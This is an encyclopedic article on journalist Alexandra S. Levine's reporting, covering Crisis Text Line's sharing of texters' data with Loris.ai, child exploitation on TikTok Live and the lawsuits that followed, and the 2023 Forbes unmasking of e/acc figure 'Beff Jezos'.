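# Alexandra S. Levine's reporting on technology companies, AI and platform harms

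## Technology policy and the Crisis Text Line investigation at Politico, 2019 to 2022

Alexandra S. Levine is an American journalist who reports on technology companies and the harm their products and data practices can do. She ran New York Today, a daily New York Times newsletter, for three years before Politico hired her in February 2019. In February 2022 she moved to Forbes as a senior writer on technology and innovation, where she investigated child exploitation on TikTok. She had left the Forbes staff by early 2025 and, judging by listings of her later stories, appears to have written for Bloomberg since. Levine has a degree in English from the University of Pennsylvania and a master's from Columbia's journalism school. She also held a fellowship in Germany and Poland on the ethics of reporting on politics, war and genocide.

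Politico hired Levine to write its Morning Tech newsletter. She took over in March 2019 from Cristiano Lima, who moved to covering Congress. In a note to staff that appears in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2019), Politico editor Marty Kady described Morning Tech as a daily briefing on technology policy. It was part of Politico Pro, the company's subscription service for policy professionals such as lobbyists, congressional aides and company lawyers.

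Many of those readers' arguments in these years were about Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If someone posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the network. Politicians of both parties wanted to narrow or repeal the law. Many Democrats thought it let companies leave harmful posts up, while many Republicans thought it let them take too much down.

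Levine turned next to questions such as what an organisation does with messages that people send it in private, on which Section 230 has little bearing. By the end of her time at Politico, she covered privacy and data protection, according to *Levine departs Politico for Forbes* (Ahmed, 2022). Her most consequential story on that beat, "Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions", came out on 28 January 2022, five days before Ahmed reported her move.

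### The hotline and its data

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that Nancy Lublin co-founded in 2013, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers, free and at any hour. The service needs transcripts of these conversations because one volunteer may hand a conversation to another, and a texter may resume it days later. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Levine's article put the total at 219 million messages since the launch, and the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* gives a figure of more than 6.7 million conversations. In a 2020 report quoted in Raicu's *Crisis Data*, a 2022 teaching case on the affair, the hotline claimed to have created the largest mental health dataset in the world.

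Crisis Text Line used AI on this material from early on. When more people wrote in than the volunteers could answer, software analysed the first messages and sorted the queue by apparent urgency, so that someone attempting suicide would not have to wait their turn. Other programs prompted the volunteers during a conversation. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes at length from a 2015 talk in which Lublin gave examples. Lublin said that a text containing both "mg" and "rubber band" was a 99 percent match for substance abuse, and that the program would then show the volunteer three drug clinics near the texter.

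The fullest account of the thinking behind all this is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), by danah boyd, a technology researcher at Microsoft who writes her name in lower case. She sat on the hotline's board from the start and chaired it from June 2020 until the beginning of January 2021. She writes that she struggled for years with the decision to sort the queue, because a first message is an unreliable guide to who is in most danger and the signals in it can be biased. She backed it anyway because someone could die if people were answered strictly in order of arrival. She also backed using old conversations to train new volunteers without asking the texters, and thought it would have been unethical not to. When someone on the board suggested automating some of the conversations, she refused outright.

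### How the conversations reached Loris.ai

In February 2016, Crisis Text Line invited academic researchers to apply for access to anonymised data, promising on the page for applicants "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, later used archived web pages and public records to trace what happened to that promise. The hotline had removed the wording by 29 July 2017, according to Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. Loris.ai was founded as a for-profit company on 16 November 2017. On 10 January 2018 it obtained a licence to use the hotline's anonymised transcripts, and by March it had a website and a trial version of its software.

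By boyd's account, the idea began with volunteers, who kept telling the board that their crisis training helped them at work and at home. Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies. The hotline needed steady income, and boyd thought the alternatives were worse. Billing insurers would have meant dealing with firms that really wanted the data, and other groups had offered to buy the data outright. The board did not want the distraction of running a business, so it let Lublin start a separate company. It kept a significant share in the company and the right to a board seat, and gave the company controlled access to anonymised conversations on terms modelled on those for researchers. Some directors saw the company as a financial cushion, while boyd says she voted yes because if more people learned to handle hard conversations, fewer might need a crisis line.

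The hotline did need money, though perhaps less urgently than this suggests. In 2016, the year before Loris, it announced $23.8 million in donations from backers including Reid Hoffman and Melinda Gates, according to VICE's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022) reported that its revenue in 2020 was $49 million. Donations can dry up, though, as boyd herself points out.

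Loris went on to sell customer-service software, which was quite different from crisis training. The software helped agents judge a customer's mood from the wording of a chat and suggested replies to suit it. Crisis transcripts are useful for building such a product because they record many upset people and the words that trained volunteers used to calm them. The company was open about where the material came from. According to the BBC, it advertised in August 2021 that insight from "analysing nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI, and its website promised to help companies "boost empathy AND bottom line".

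That figure of 200 million is somewhat doubtful. Crisis Text Line says Loris had no access to its data after the beginning of 2020. If Loris had already analysed nearly 200 million messages by then, the hotline can have added only about 20 million in the next two years, which included the worst of the pandemic. It added about 80 million in the three years after Levine's story. Loris probably used the hotline's running total in its advertising, and nobody has published how many conversations the company analysed.

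Levine also reported that Loris had pledged the hotline a share of its revenue in return for the data, and that the hotline owned part of Loris, according to Silicon Republic's summary of her findings. For at least a year and a half the two had the same chief executive, Lublin, who gave up the post at Loris in 2019 and lost the one at the hotline in 2020, according to The Hedgehog Review (2022). Reierson complains that Lublin was on both sides of the deal. The board debated the arrangement and voted on it, so she did not act alone, but she was chief executive of both parties to the contract.

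### The dispute over consent and anonymisation

Crisis Text Line responded that the arrangement had always been public, that texters had agreed to it, that the data contained nothing that could identify anyone, and that Levine's story had "cherry-picked and omitted information" about its privacy policies.

The hotline was partly right about its openness. VICE noted that some of the most alarming details had been public since 2018, on Loris's own website and in Lublin's talks. Levine was also not the first to object. Reierson had raised his concerns inside the organisation, which dismissed him in August 2021, and that November he published a 13-page letter about the hotline's ethics. But many of the people closest to the service had been unaware of the details. Raicu writes that some volunteers were shocked to learn that the for-profit company existed when a petition against the data sharing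 circulated.

Anyone who texted the hotline received an automatic reply saying that continuing to text meant accepting its terms, with a link to a long legal agreement. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Levine that this might well amount to legal consent, but doubted that it was "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". On the hotline's side, boyd wrote in her essay that she had known nobody would read the terms and had advised everyone involved to proceed on that assumption. She had made sure that volunteers could tell texters how to have their data deleted by sending a codeword, but texters had to ask about it first.

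If texters did not knowingly agree, the defence of sharing their data has to be that it was anonymised and served a worthwhile purpose. Eysenbach, who edits the medical journal that published Reierson's commentary, points out that scientists may usually study anonymised records without asking each person, and that consent is often impractical in emergencies. But in those cases an independent review board weighs the risk first, and many companies have no such board. The hotline did have a committee of outside ethicists and academics to advise on sharing data with researchers. In a follow-up for Forbes on 24 February 2022, Levine reported that the hotline had not told this committee about Loris. Reierson cites one of its members, the physician Megan Ranney, as saying the same.

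Anonymised messages can still reveal who wrote them. Someone in a crisis may mention a school, a diagnosis or a brother's arrest, and a reader who knows the family could recognise them. Privacy experts told Levine how hard it is to anonymise such text completely, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. boyd already knew of the risk and was stung by the suggestion that the board had been naive about it. She explained that researchers' contracts forbade them to try to identify anyone precisely because the anonymisation might fail. That safeguard is reasonable, but it meant the hotline was relying on the good conduct of whoever held the data, and Loris had commercial reasons to get as much out of the transcripts as it could.

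The hotline cited two endorsements as evidence that its scrubbing was sound. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, had called it "a model steward of personal data" in 2018, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). The other endorsement was a 2019 paper in Eysenbach's journal on the hotline's programme for researchers, but the paper dealt with noncommercial sharing, and one of its co-authors was the hotline's chief data scientist. EPIC (2022) replied within days that it had based its praise on a conversation about academic research, had never examined the hotline's data practices, and had not discussed Loris with the hotline.

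Beyond its technical argument, EPIC held that making money from people's most vulnerable moments was wrong, however well the data was anonymized and whatever the terms of service permitted. WIRED's essay *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* made a similar case with a thought experiment. Would you keep texting if the hotline's first reply told you that it would use the conversation to help a for-profit company build a customer-support tool? On this view, the data sharing harms everyone who might one day need help and now hesitates to ask for it.

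Nobody has measured how large that damage was. Eysenbach cites research in which people distrusted commercial use of their health data more than its use for pure research, which fits the worry. The hotline's total rose from 6.7 million conversations to nearly 10 million by the start of 2025, so there is no sign of a collapse in traffic. But the hotline had stopped sharing data with Loris by then, and the total doesn't include people who decided not to write.

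The objection in principle is harder for the hotline to answer. In her essay, boyd defends each use of the data by asking whether it helps people in crisis. Sorting the queue and training volunteers pass that test easily, and research passes if the hotline chooses projects carefully. Sharing data with Loris passes only on the hope that workplace training would spread enough empathy to reduce the need for crisis lines, and little of that hope remained by the time the company was helping retailers with annoyed customers. She reached the same conclusion about her own vote: "Knowing what I know now, I would not have."

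### The end of the arrangement

Levine's article appeared on a Friday, and Crisis Text Line spent the weekend defending itself on Twitter and in an open letter. On Monday 31 January, Brendan Carr, a commissioner of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcast networks, wrote to the hotline asking it to stop sharing data with Loris "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines". The FCC helps to administer the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a separate service. That evening, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the data-sharing relationship and had asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The hotline also put a plain summary at the top of its terms of service.

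The hotline credited its "community's concerns" and did not mention Carr. Either way, it is hard to believe that the decision would have come that Monday without the article, though it might have come later in the year. The board had frozen the agreement during the upheaval of 2020, boyd wrote, and had committed to reconsidering the relationship in 2022 under a new chief executive. So no new conversations were reaching Loris when Levine published. Her reporting ended a dormant contract that the board could have revived, but did not settle what would happen to the material Loris already had.

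Deleting transcripts does not remove what a model has already learned from them, because the model stores those patterns as numbers in its own software. VICE noted in February 2022 that there had been no comment on whether Loris would keep selling products made with texters' data. Loris had told Politico only that its AI had since "evolved" to include e-commerce and other business data, which suggests that the hotline's share of the data had shrunk but leaves open whether any remained.

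In March 2022, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate how the hotline obtained consent. Reierson complained about the 2019 paper, saying that several of its authors had not declared their ties to the hotline and that none had mentioned Loris, which had been operating for months when they submitted the paper. Eysenbach's journal found no wrongdoing that would justify a retraction, but published a correction that described the authors' relationships in more detail.

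In January 2025, Dena Trujillo, by then the hotline's chief executive, stated in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025) that it had cut all ties with Loris in 2022, had required the return or deletion of the data, and had never gained financially from sharing it. If so, the revenue that was supposed to help pay for crisis counselling never arrived. Trujillo had sat on the hotline's board and worked for Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris, though she declared both roles and has never held shares in Loris. She does not discuss the software in her letter.

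Contentsquare, which analyses how customers behave on websites, completed its purchase of Loris on 23 October 2025 and now advertises a product called Conversation Intelligence, "powered by Loris" (Contentsquare, 2025).

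## Child exploitation on TikTok: the 2022 Forbes investigations and their use in court

On 27 April 2022, less than three months after moving to Forbes, Levine published "How TikTok Live Became 'A Strip Club Filled With 15-Year-Olds'". TikTok is a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On its livestreaming feature, TikTok Live, a host broadcasts in real time while viewers type comments. Levine reviewed hundreds of recent livestreams and found that viewers used the comments to talk girls into sexualised performances and rewarded those who complied.

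Viewers paid partly in virtual gifts. A viewer buys coins from TikTok and spends them on gifts, such as a picture of a flower or a toy, which the host can later turn into cash. TikTok keeps about half of the money, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025), the fuller public version of a lawsuit Utah brought in June 2024. Other viewers used payment apps outside TikTok, where its rules on gifts did not apply. One 14-year-old told her viewers they were paying her bills. Some performances were only suggestive, while others involved nudity.

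TikTok's rules already forbade much of this. Hosts had to be at least 16, and nobody under 18 could send or receive gifts, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Knew Live Video Feature ‘Groomed’ Minors, Utah AG Claims* (2025). So a 14-year-old host who collected gifts was breaking both rules, and TikTok was failing to enforce them. In a June 2022 document that Utah later quoted, the company admitted that it had no way to verify identity and so could not systematically keep minors from going live or sending gifts.

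TikTok told Forbes that it had "robust policies and measures" to protect teenagers and that it immediately revoked access to features when it found accounts that did not meet its age requirements. Utah calls this statement false, citing among other evidence an employee who found "numerous under 18s on LIVE" but could not get the accounts banned because TikTok's policy did not allow bans on suspicion of being under 18. But TikTok's rules allowed 16- and 17-year-olds to host until late 2022, and the company had promised to act on accounts it found to be too young, not on every account it suspected. The statement may have been literally true and still have given parents the wrong idea of how often TikTok looked for underage users.

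### Moderators and private accounts

Levine's next big TikTok story, published on 4 August 2022, was about the people who remove such material. Companies that find images or video of child sexual abuse or exploitation, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports. At the time, companies could keep the material for 90 days after reporting it to help the police. Federal law requires them to store it securely and to let as few employees as possible see it.

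Former moderators at Teleperformance, a contractor that reviewed videos for TikTok, told Forbes that the company had handled child sexual abuse material (CSAM) carelessly. Nasser, who had joined a project to train TikTok's AI to recognise the worst videos, said that within days trainers showed his class images and videos of children being abused, all of which TikTok had removed from the app. Whitney Turner, who worked in El Paso, described a shared spreadsheet called "Daily Required Reading" with thousands of examples of forbidden posts. She estimated that about a quarter of it was CSAM. Another former employee thought that hundreds of people in El Paso alone could open the file, and Nasser said that staff could open it from home. Turner reported the spreadsheet to the FBI and met an agent in June 2022.

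TikTok replied that its training materials had "strict access controls" and contained no visual examples of CSAM, but conceded that outside firms might have their own processes. It said it did not have enough detail to confirm that the spreadsheet existed. Teleperformance said it used no videos with explicit child abuse in training and stored none in its "calibration tools", but did not explain what those tools were.

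Levine's evidence here was testimony. She could hardly have checked the file herself, because possessing such images is generally a felony. The testimony was fairly good, since it came from people who had worked in El Paso and in Boise, Idaho, at various times between 2019 and 2022, and three of them remembered seeing the material during training. Teleperformance's denial was incomplete, because it mentioned only videos and Turner had described pictures as well. The company later went further in its denial. *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, cites a spokesperson as saying that the company had audited itself and found no sign that anyone had used or opened CSAM images in training. The suit cites Levine's article but relies mostly on the Bureau's own work with TIME on moderators in Colombia.

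People have to view some of this material, because a program can learn to recognise abuse only from examples that people have labelled. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told Levine that trainers could make up examples for new staff instead of using real ones. Neither labelling examples nor training staff would explain why hundreds of people needed access to the file.

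In November 2022 Levine reported that people were sharing CSAM by posting it on TikTok in videos visible only to the logged-in user, then sharing the account passwords, which TikTok's rules prohibit. The Christian Post's *TikTok loophole allows users to post illegal child sex abuse material* recounts how Seara Adair, a child abuse survivor who campaigns on the subject, discovered the practice in March 2022 when a stranger tagged her in a video. She alerted the Department of Homeland Security, and an agent told her the department was looking into it. Forbes later identified many such accounts itself and wrote that new ones appeared as quickly as TikTok banned the old ones.

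TikTok answered that it had "zero tolerance" for CSAM, and that it removed the material, banned the accounts and reported them whenever it became aware of it. *Parents Beware*, a report from the US Christian broadcaster CBN, says TikTok also told Forbes that it moderated private videos as well as public ones. That is compatible with what Levine found, because TikTok's software could have checked every private video and still missed many that showed abuse. Adair's complaint was that accounts full of abuse were "slipping through their AI". The bans that Forbes recorded show that TikTok was catching some of these accounts. But viewers who had gone looking for the material were unlikely to report it, so TikTok had to depend on its software more for private videos than for public ones.

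### Project Meramec

Most of the evidence on how TikTok reacted to the April article comes from Utah's lawsuit, which quotes the company's internal documents. Utah first filed the complaint with many of those passages redacted, and TikTok asked the court to keep them hidden. The court partly refused in December 2024, and Utah filed a less redacted version on 3 January 2025.

The released passages are still allegations. Utah chose which phrases to quote, and the public cannot read most of the documents they come from. When similar material from other states' cases reached the press in October 2024, TikTok objected that the complaint relied on misleading quotes and on outdated documents taken out of context.

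According to the complaint, TikTok responded to Levine's article with a formal investigation called Project Meramec and presented the results to staff at a "Safety Summit" in May 2022. The investigation found that 112,000 users aged 13 to 15 had hosted livestreams in January 2022, when the minimum age for hosting was 16. Adults had sent these children a significant number of direct messages, which Utah interprets as a sign of grooming. TikTok also counted one million gifts that month in what it called "transactional gifting", much of it in return for sexual content. Gifts differ in price, so the count does not show how much money changed hands.

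TikTok had labelled all 112,000 hosts "L1", its internal category for users between 13 and 15. Children do lie about their age, as TikTok staff complained, but the company's own systems had placed these hosts in a group too young to go live. The complaint does not specify whether the label was already on their accounts in January or whether analysts worked out the ages afterwards. If it was already there, TikTok could have blocked them from hosting without any new way of checking identity. If the ages were worked out later, the failure is less stark.

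Elsewhere in the complaint, Utah says that "hundreds of thousands" of children aged 13 to 15 got around the restrictions. The only monthly figure it gives for that age group is 112,000, so the larger number would have to cover a longer period. Utah doesn't explain how it arrived at the larger number.

The project also looked at how TikTok chose which livestreams to promote. TikTok's recommendation software favoured streams that attracted gifts. Sexualised streams attracted gifts, so the software showed them to more people, who could send more gifts. According to one internal document, such content "hits most of business' metrics of success". The system could produce this outcome without anyone at TikTok intending it, but the company had documented it by May 2022.

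Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) described the inquiry for NPR in *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents*, three months before Utah's release. They also write that TikTok launched it after the Forbes report, and that officials found a "high" number of underage streamers receiving gifts or coins for undressing. Their account and Utah's both rely on TikTok's own documents, so they support each other on what the company concluded but don't independently verify its numbers.

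However, another paragraph of the complaint places Project Meramec in "early 2022", which is a little early for a response to a story published on 27 April. Levine had asked TikTok for comment before she published, and the complaint quotes employees discussing the coming article, so TikTok may have started work before that date and still have been reacting to her. Analysts could also have pulled the January figures months later. Or TikTok may have already had the project under way, then found it more urgent and easier to justify once Levine got in touch.

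In May 2022, Utah says, TikTok also assessed how "valuable" its young hosts were before deciding whether to raise the minimum age. It counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had spent over seven million minutes live. That is an average of about 18 minutes each, so most can't have been regular broadcasters. About six months later, TikTok raised the minimum age for hosting from 16 to 18. Utah says TikTok delayed the change because it put revenue first. Six months is longer than TikTok needed to count the affected users, which a company would probably want to do before changing such a rule, and its own inquiry had already found children in danger.

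### What TikTok already knew

According to the complaint, people at TikTok had raised the problem before Levine's article. In June 2021, ten months before it was published, a senior employee wrote that TikTok had "very limited options to protect minors from live content" and should consider blocking all 13-to-15-year-olds from even watching it. Utah believes that TikTok never did so. In December 2021, company leaders suggested a "much much higher bar" for access to Live.

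In February 2022, TikTok employees were arguing about Live in an internal chat. One wrote that it was "irresponsible from us to expect that users will use LIVE wisely". Another doubted that they could get more restrictions, because Live was "such a huge part of the strategy for the platform". That month, according to Utah, two leaders at the company knew of agencies that recruited minors to produce CSAM and make money from it on Live. In a TikTok safety survey in March, users said they associated Live with sexual performances for money.

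When news of the Forbes article spread, one employee remarked, "I think it's the story we've been waiting for". The people who worked on safety already had the facts but lacked the authority to act on them. Outside reporting can help staff in that position by making it harder for the company to do nothing and giving them something to show their superiors.

The BBC had already reported in July 2019 that hosts were pressing young fans for gifts, and TikTok promised to strengthen its policies. According to Utah, little changed, and in 2022 the company formally dropped its policy limiting hosts who solicit gifts with promises. Press attention did not reliably produce change at TikTok, so it is harder to assume that it did in 2022.

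Levine's article probably caused the formal inquiry, or at least affected its timing, since Utah's complaint and NPR's reporting both say so. It is less certain that the article led to the new age limit. Staff had wanted restrictions for at least a year, and others, including a YouTube investigator in September 2022, published similar findings before TikTok changed the rule. The article may well have brought the change forward, but TikTok might eventually have made it anyway.

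It is also unclear how much the new limit helped. In written answers to the US Senate, TikTok (2024) listed its protections for teenagers, including limits on livestreaming and gifts, private accounts by default and a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day. Utah argues that an age limit does little when children can give a false birthday. It cites a CNN test from April 2023, in which an account registered to a 14-year-old was getting sexually suggestive livestreams within 17 minutes. It also cites advocates who told a TikTok director in 2023 that they were seeing more teenagers in sexualised streams that adults controlled. The advocates had reported the streams, but TikTok had found no violation. This suggests that the problem outlasted the rule change, but Utah does not seem to offer a later count to compare with the 112,000, so the problem could have shrunk or grown.

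### The lawsuits in late 2026

The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024) opened the case in June 2024. Levine covered it for Forbes under a headline that quoted Utah's description of TikTok Live as "a virtual strip club", a phrase close to the headline of her 2022 article. The complaint takes most of its evidence from TikTok's documents and doesn't depend on her reporting. It cites the 2022 article, with her name in a footnote, to show when the problem became public.

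Utah is suing TikTok under the state's consumer protection law. It argues that TikTok deceived users about how safe Live was and the cut it took from gifts. It also argues that profiting from sexual exploitation and other crimes on Live, including money laundering, was an unconscionable business practice. TikTok had investigated the money laundering internally in 2021.

TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds, according to KSL's *Lawsuit alleging TikTok allows for the sexual exploitation of minors can advance*. It argued that Utah's courts had no jurisdiction over it, that a federal law, Section 230, protected it as a publisher of other people's content, and that consumer law did not apply to a free service. Judge Coral Sanchez rejected all three arguments in February 2025 (date from Deseret News, 2025). She found that TikTok directed its business at people in Utah and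 that they gave it their attention and personal data in exchange for the app. She held that Section 230 did not apply because the state wanted "to hold TikTok liable for its own conduct".

Sanchez's answer on Section 230 matters beyond Utah. If the harm is what a girl does on camera, TikTok is merely hosting someone else's content, but the harm could also come from the payment system that rewards her and the software that promotes her to more viewers, both of which TikTok built. The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. At that stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, and Sanchez did not decide whether they were true.

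As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether they are. A 2026 report by FOX 13, a Utah television station, described the state's TikTok suits as still pending. MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026) gives a trial date of 7 June 2027, but that date seems to be for a separate suit that Utah filed in October 2023 over features it considers addictive. Nobody seems to have reported a trial date for the Live case.

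Hawaii sued TikTok and ByteDance on 3 December 2025. The State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint* (2025) is mainly about addictive design and misleading claims of safety, but it also quotes the "strip club" line from Levine's article to support its allegation that TikTok's age checks are deficient. A footnote credits her by name but misdates the article to December 2022, although the web address beside it shows the correct April date. Hawaii is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. No ruling seems to have been reported so far.

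Other states have got further. Minnesota's suit, which alleges that the currency on TikTok Live is an illegal money-transmission scheme, survived a motion to dismiss in March 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). In September TikTok settled Alabama's claims that it had harmed children and misled users about safety, so no court decided whether those claims were right. Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* reports that the company also agreed to usage limits and age verification.

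On 10 September 2026, a Texas judge held that TikTok had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading users about its filtering of videos for minors and the protection its "Restricted Mode" setting gave them (Reuters, *Texas judge rules TikTok misled users on child safety feature*, 2026). Texas had argued that TikTok promised to remove posts that broke its rules but classified some of them internally as "hard to find" and left them up. The ruling concerns filtering rather than gifts or livestreams.

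## The December 2023 Forbes article that named "Beff Jezos"

Forbes published "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?" on 1 December 2023, in Emily Baker-White's section of its website. People sometimes credit Levine jointly with Baker-White, but no source has been found showing that Levine had any part in the article. Mike Solana replied angrily the next day in his newsletter, Pirate Wires. His piece, *Thot Police*, named Baker-White as the reporter and Alex Konrad as a contributor. Solana had obtained some of Baker-White's emails and wanted to blame the whole Forbes technology team, so he would probably have mentioned Levine if he had known she was involved. Levine was a senior writer at Forbes at the time, which may be why people credit her.

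The article revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account @BasedBeffJezos on X, formerly Twitter. Verdon had also founded Extropic, a startup designing computer chips for AI. His pseudonym was a play on the name of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and under that name he was the best-known advocate of a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

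### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of e/acc want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible, and they oppose regulation that would slow it. The earliest known trace of the movement is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, including Verdon. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 29 December 2023, four weeks after the Forbes article, Verdon recalled that pessimism about the future had been spreading online in late 2021 and early 2022 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He thought this pessimism could be self-fulfilling, and set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" against it.

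Verdon takes his main argument from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Living things survive by finding and burning usable energy, and he holds that matter is more likely to end up in arrangements that do this well. He thinks a civilisation is the same kind of system and must either keep growing and using more energy or decline, and he sees AI as the best means of growth. Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, and people would still have to decide whether more growth is good.

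The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, whose members use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that an AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, so they want developers to be cautious. Most e/acc supporters think this risk is negligible, or that many competing AI systems would contain it better than a government could. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Verdon suspected that established AI companies were using talk of doom to win rules that would keep smaller competitors out. His critics are most alarmed by a passage in the movement's manifesto where the founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

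By late 2023 the movement's supporters included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator. Both had added "e/acc" to their X profiles, according to Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*. That November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The Free Press described the struggle as partly a contest between effective altruism and e/acc. Forbes published its article less than two weeks later, when interest in who was behind e/acc had grown.

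### How Forbes identified Verdon

Verdon had spoken as Jezos in live audio conversations on X and under his own name in scientific talks. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the two voices and found they matched. Verdon said Forbes had also gone through company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and looked at his private Facebook account. A forensic voice comparison can make an identification much more likely but can't prove it, so the documents mattered too.

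By Verdon's account, the first reporter to approach him, on a Thursday, did not have all the information. Forbes staff then pooled their notes "across the organization", after which "they had way too much". This suggests that more than one person at Forbes had been gathering material, though it does not identify Levine as one of them. The reporters also contacted Extropic's investors, who warned Verdon that the story was coming. He then confirmed in an interview with Forbes that he was Jezos. He told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian", according to Studio Dirt, a culture newsletter.

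Solana thought the interview was a mistake. He argued that without it, Forbes would have had only an unverified name and criticism from a few professors. That seems unlikely, given the voice match and Verdon's own view of how much the reporters knew. Refusing to talk would have made Verdon look less like a willing participant, but Forbes could probably have named him anyway.

### Whether Forbes should have named him

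Baker-White and her editors decided that naming Verdon was in the "public interest", according to the emails Solana obtained. Judging by their critics' accounts, they reasoned that Jezos led a movement that was gaining influence in Silicon Valley and that powerful investors were promoting, so the public had an interest in knowing who he was. Verdon remembered the reporters giving a simpler reason, that he had just reached 50,000 followers. The follower count was probably only part of the case, because the passages Solana quotes from the article are about the movement and its powerful admirers.

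Solana called the article a dox. Doxxing means publishing identifying information about someone against their wishes, but some people reserve the word for more dangerous details such as a home address or phone number. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, told Verdon he had understood it in roughly that narrower sense. Solana thought the choice of word didn't matter, and he was right, because whether naming Jezos was justified doesn't depend on what it's called. Verdon had believed that doxxing was illegal unless the public interest required it. In the United States, journalists may generally print a person's true name, so whether to name him was mostly a question of ethics.

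Solana's first objection was that Verdon had too little power to be a fair target. He had an early-stage startup and an account most people had never heard of. Verdon told Fridman that he had left Google, moved back in with his parents and sold his car to start building. But in the same interview he said "a lot of executives" and AI companies cared what his community thought of any move they made. He may have been exaggerating, but if he did act as a check on the most powerful companies in AI, he can hardly have been a harmless joker.

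Forbes named Verdon against his wishes, so it needed a good reason, though reporters often publish facts that their subjects would rather hide. Solana's claim that Verdon gave the interview under "extreme emotional duress" is harder to assess. Verdon said "they had me cornered" and that he wanted to get ahead of the story for the sake of his company. Asking for comment puts pressure on anyone who is about to be exposed, but publishing without asking would have been worse. Still, his cooperation doesn't count as consent to being named, because he believed that Forbes would go ahead without it.

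Solana also defended anonymity in general, pointing out that political writers in the early United States used pseudonyms and that people with unpopular opinions about public health or crime have needed them more recently. Verdon gave similar reasons for using one. He said that under his own name he had been restricting his thoughts as well as his speech, and that he wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his career. He feared that people who disliked those ideas would now know "where to apply pressure" to silence him. These are good reasons for using a pseudonym, but he didn't tell Fridman about any specific threat to his safety.

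In June 2020, Marc Hochstein, then executive editor of the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, set out when his newsroom would override such reasons. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had received death threats, had just deleted the posts on his blog, Slate Star Codex, because The New York Times planned to print his surname. Hochstein wrote that outing someone should be "a rare exception" for cases where the public has "a compelling interest in knowing", such as when the person is a proven scammer, and that "human interest" was not enough. But he pushed his reporters to find and print companies' full legal names, because this helps hold them to account. Forbes had never promised to follow CoinDesk's rule, so failing this test would not mean that Baker-White broke Forbes policy.

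An audience of 50,000 does not meet the standard. Followers could already read and judge everything Jezos wrote without knowing his real name. If popularity were enough, any pseudonymous writer who succeeded would lose protection, which was Verdon's complaint.

Jezos's famous admirers add a little to the case for identifying him. Andreessen had called him one of the "patron saints of techno-optimism", according to BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic*. Knowing who inspires a powerful investor is interesting, but Andreessen is responsible for his own opinions, and reporters could question him about them without identifying Jezos.

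Verdon's company gave Forbes a better argument for naming him. As Jezos, he urged people to speed up AI and resist regulation while he was developing hardware to run AI, so he stood to gain if they agreed. His readers couldn't allow for this because he kept the company separate from the account. BetaKit also lists Tan, a prominent supporter of the movement Verdon founded, among Extropic's investors, although it is not clear when Tan invested or when he learned who Jezos was. Verdon may well have believed everything he posted, but people usually expect even sincere writers to disclose such an interest.

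BuzzFeed had set off a similar dispute in February 2022 when it named the pseudonymous founders of Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital artworks. Fortune (2022) quoted the journalist Jeff Bercovici, who asked why nobody objects when Forbes and Bloomberg list rich people who would rather keep their wealth secret. The case for naming was stronger there, because members of the public had bought the founders' product and could reasonably ask who had their money. Extropic, by contrast, had no chip on sale in December 2023 and was still working largely in secret.

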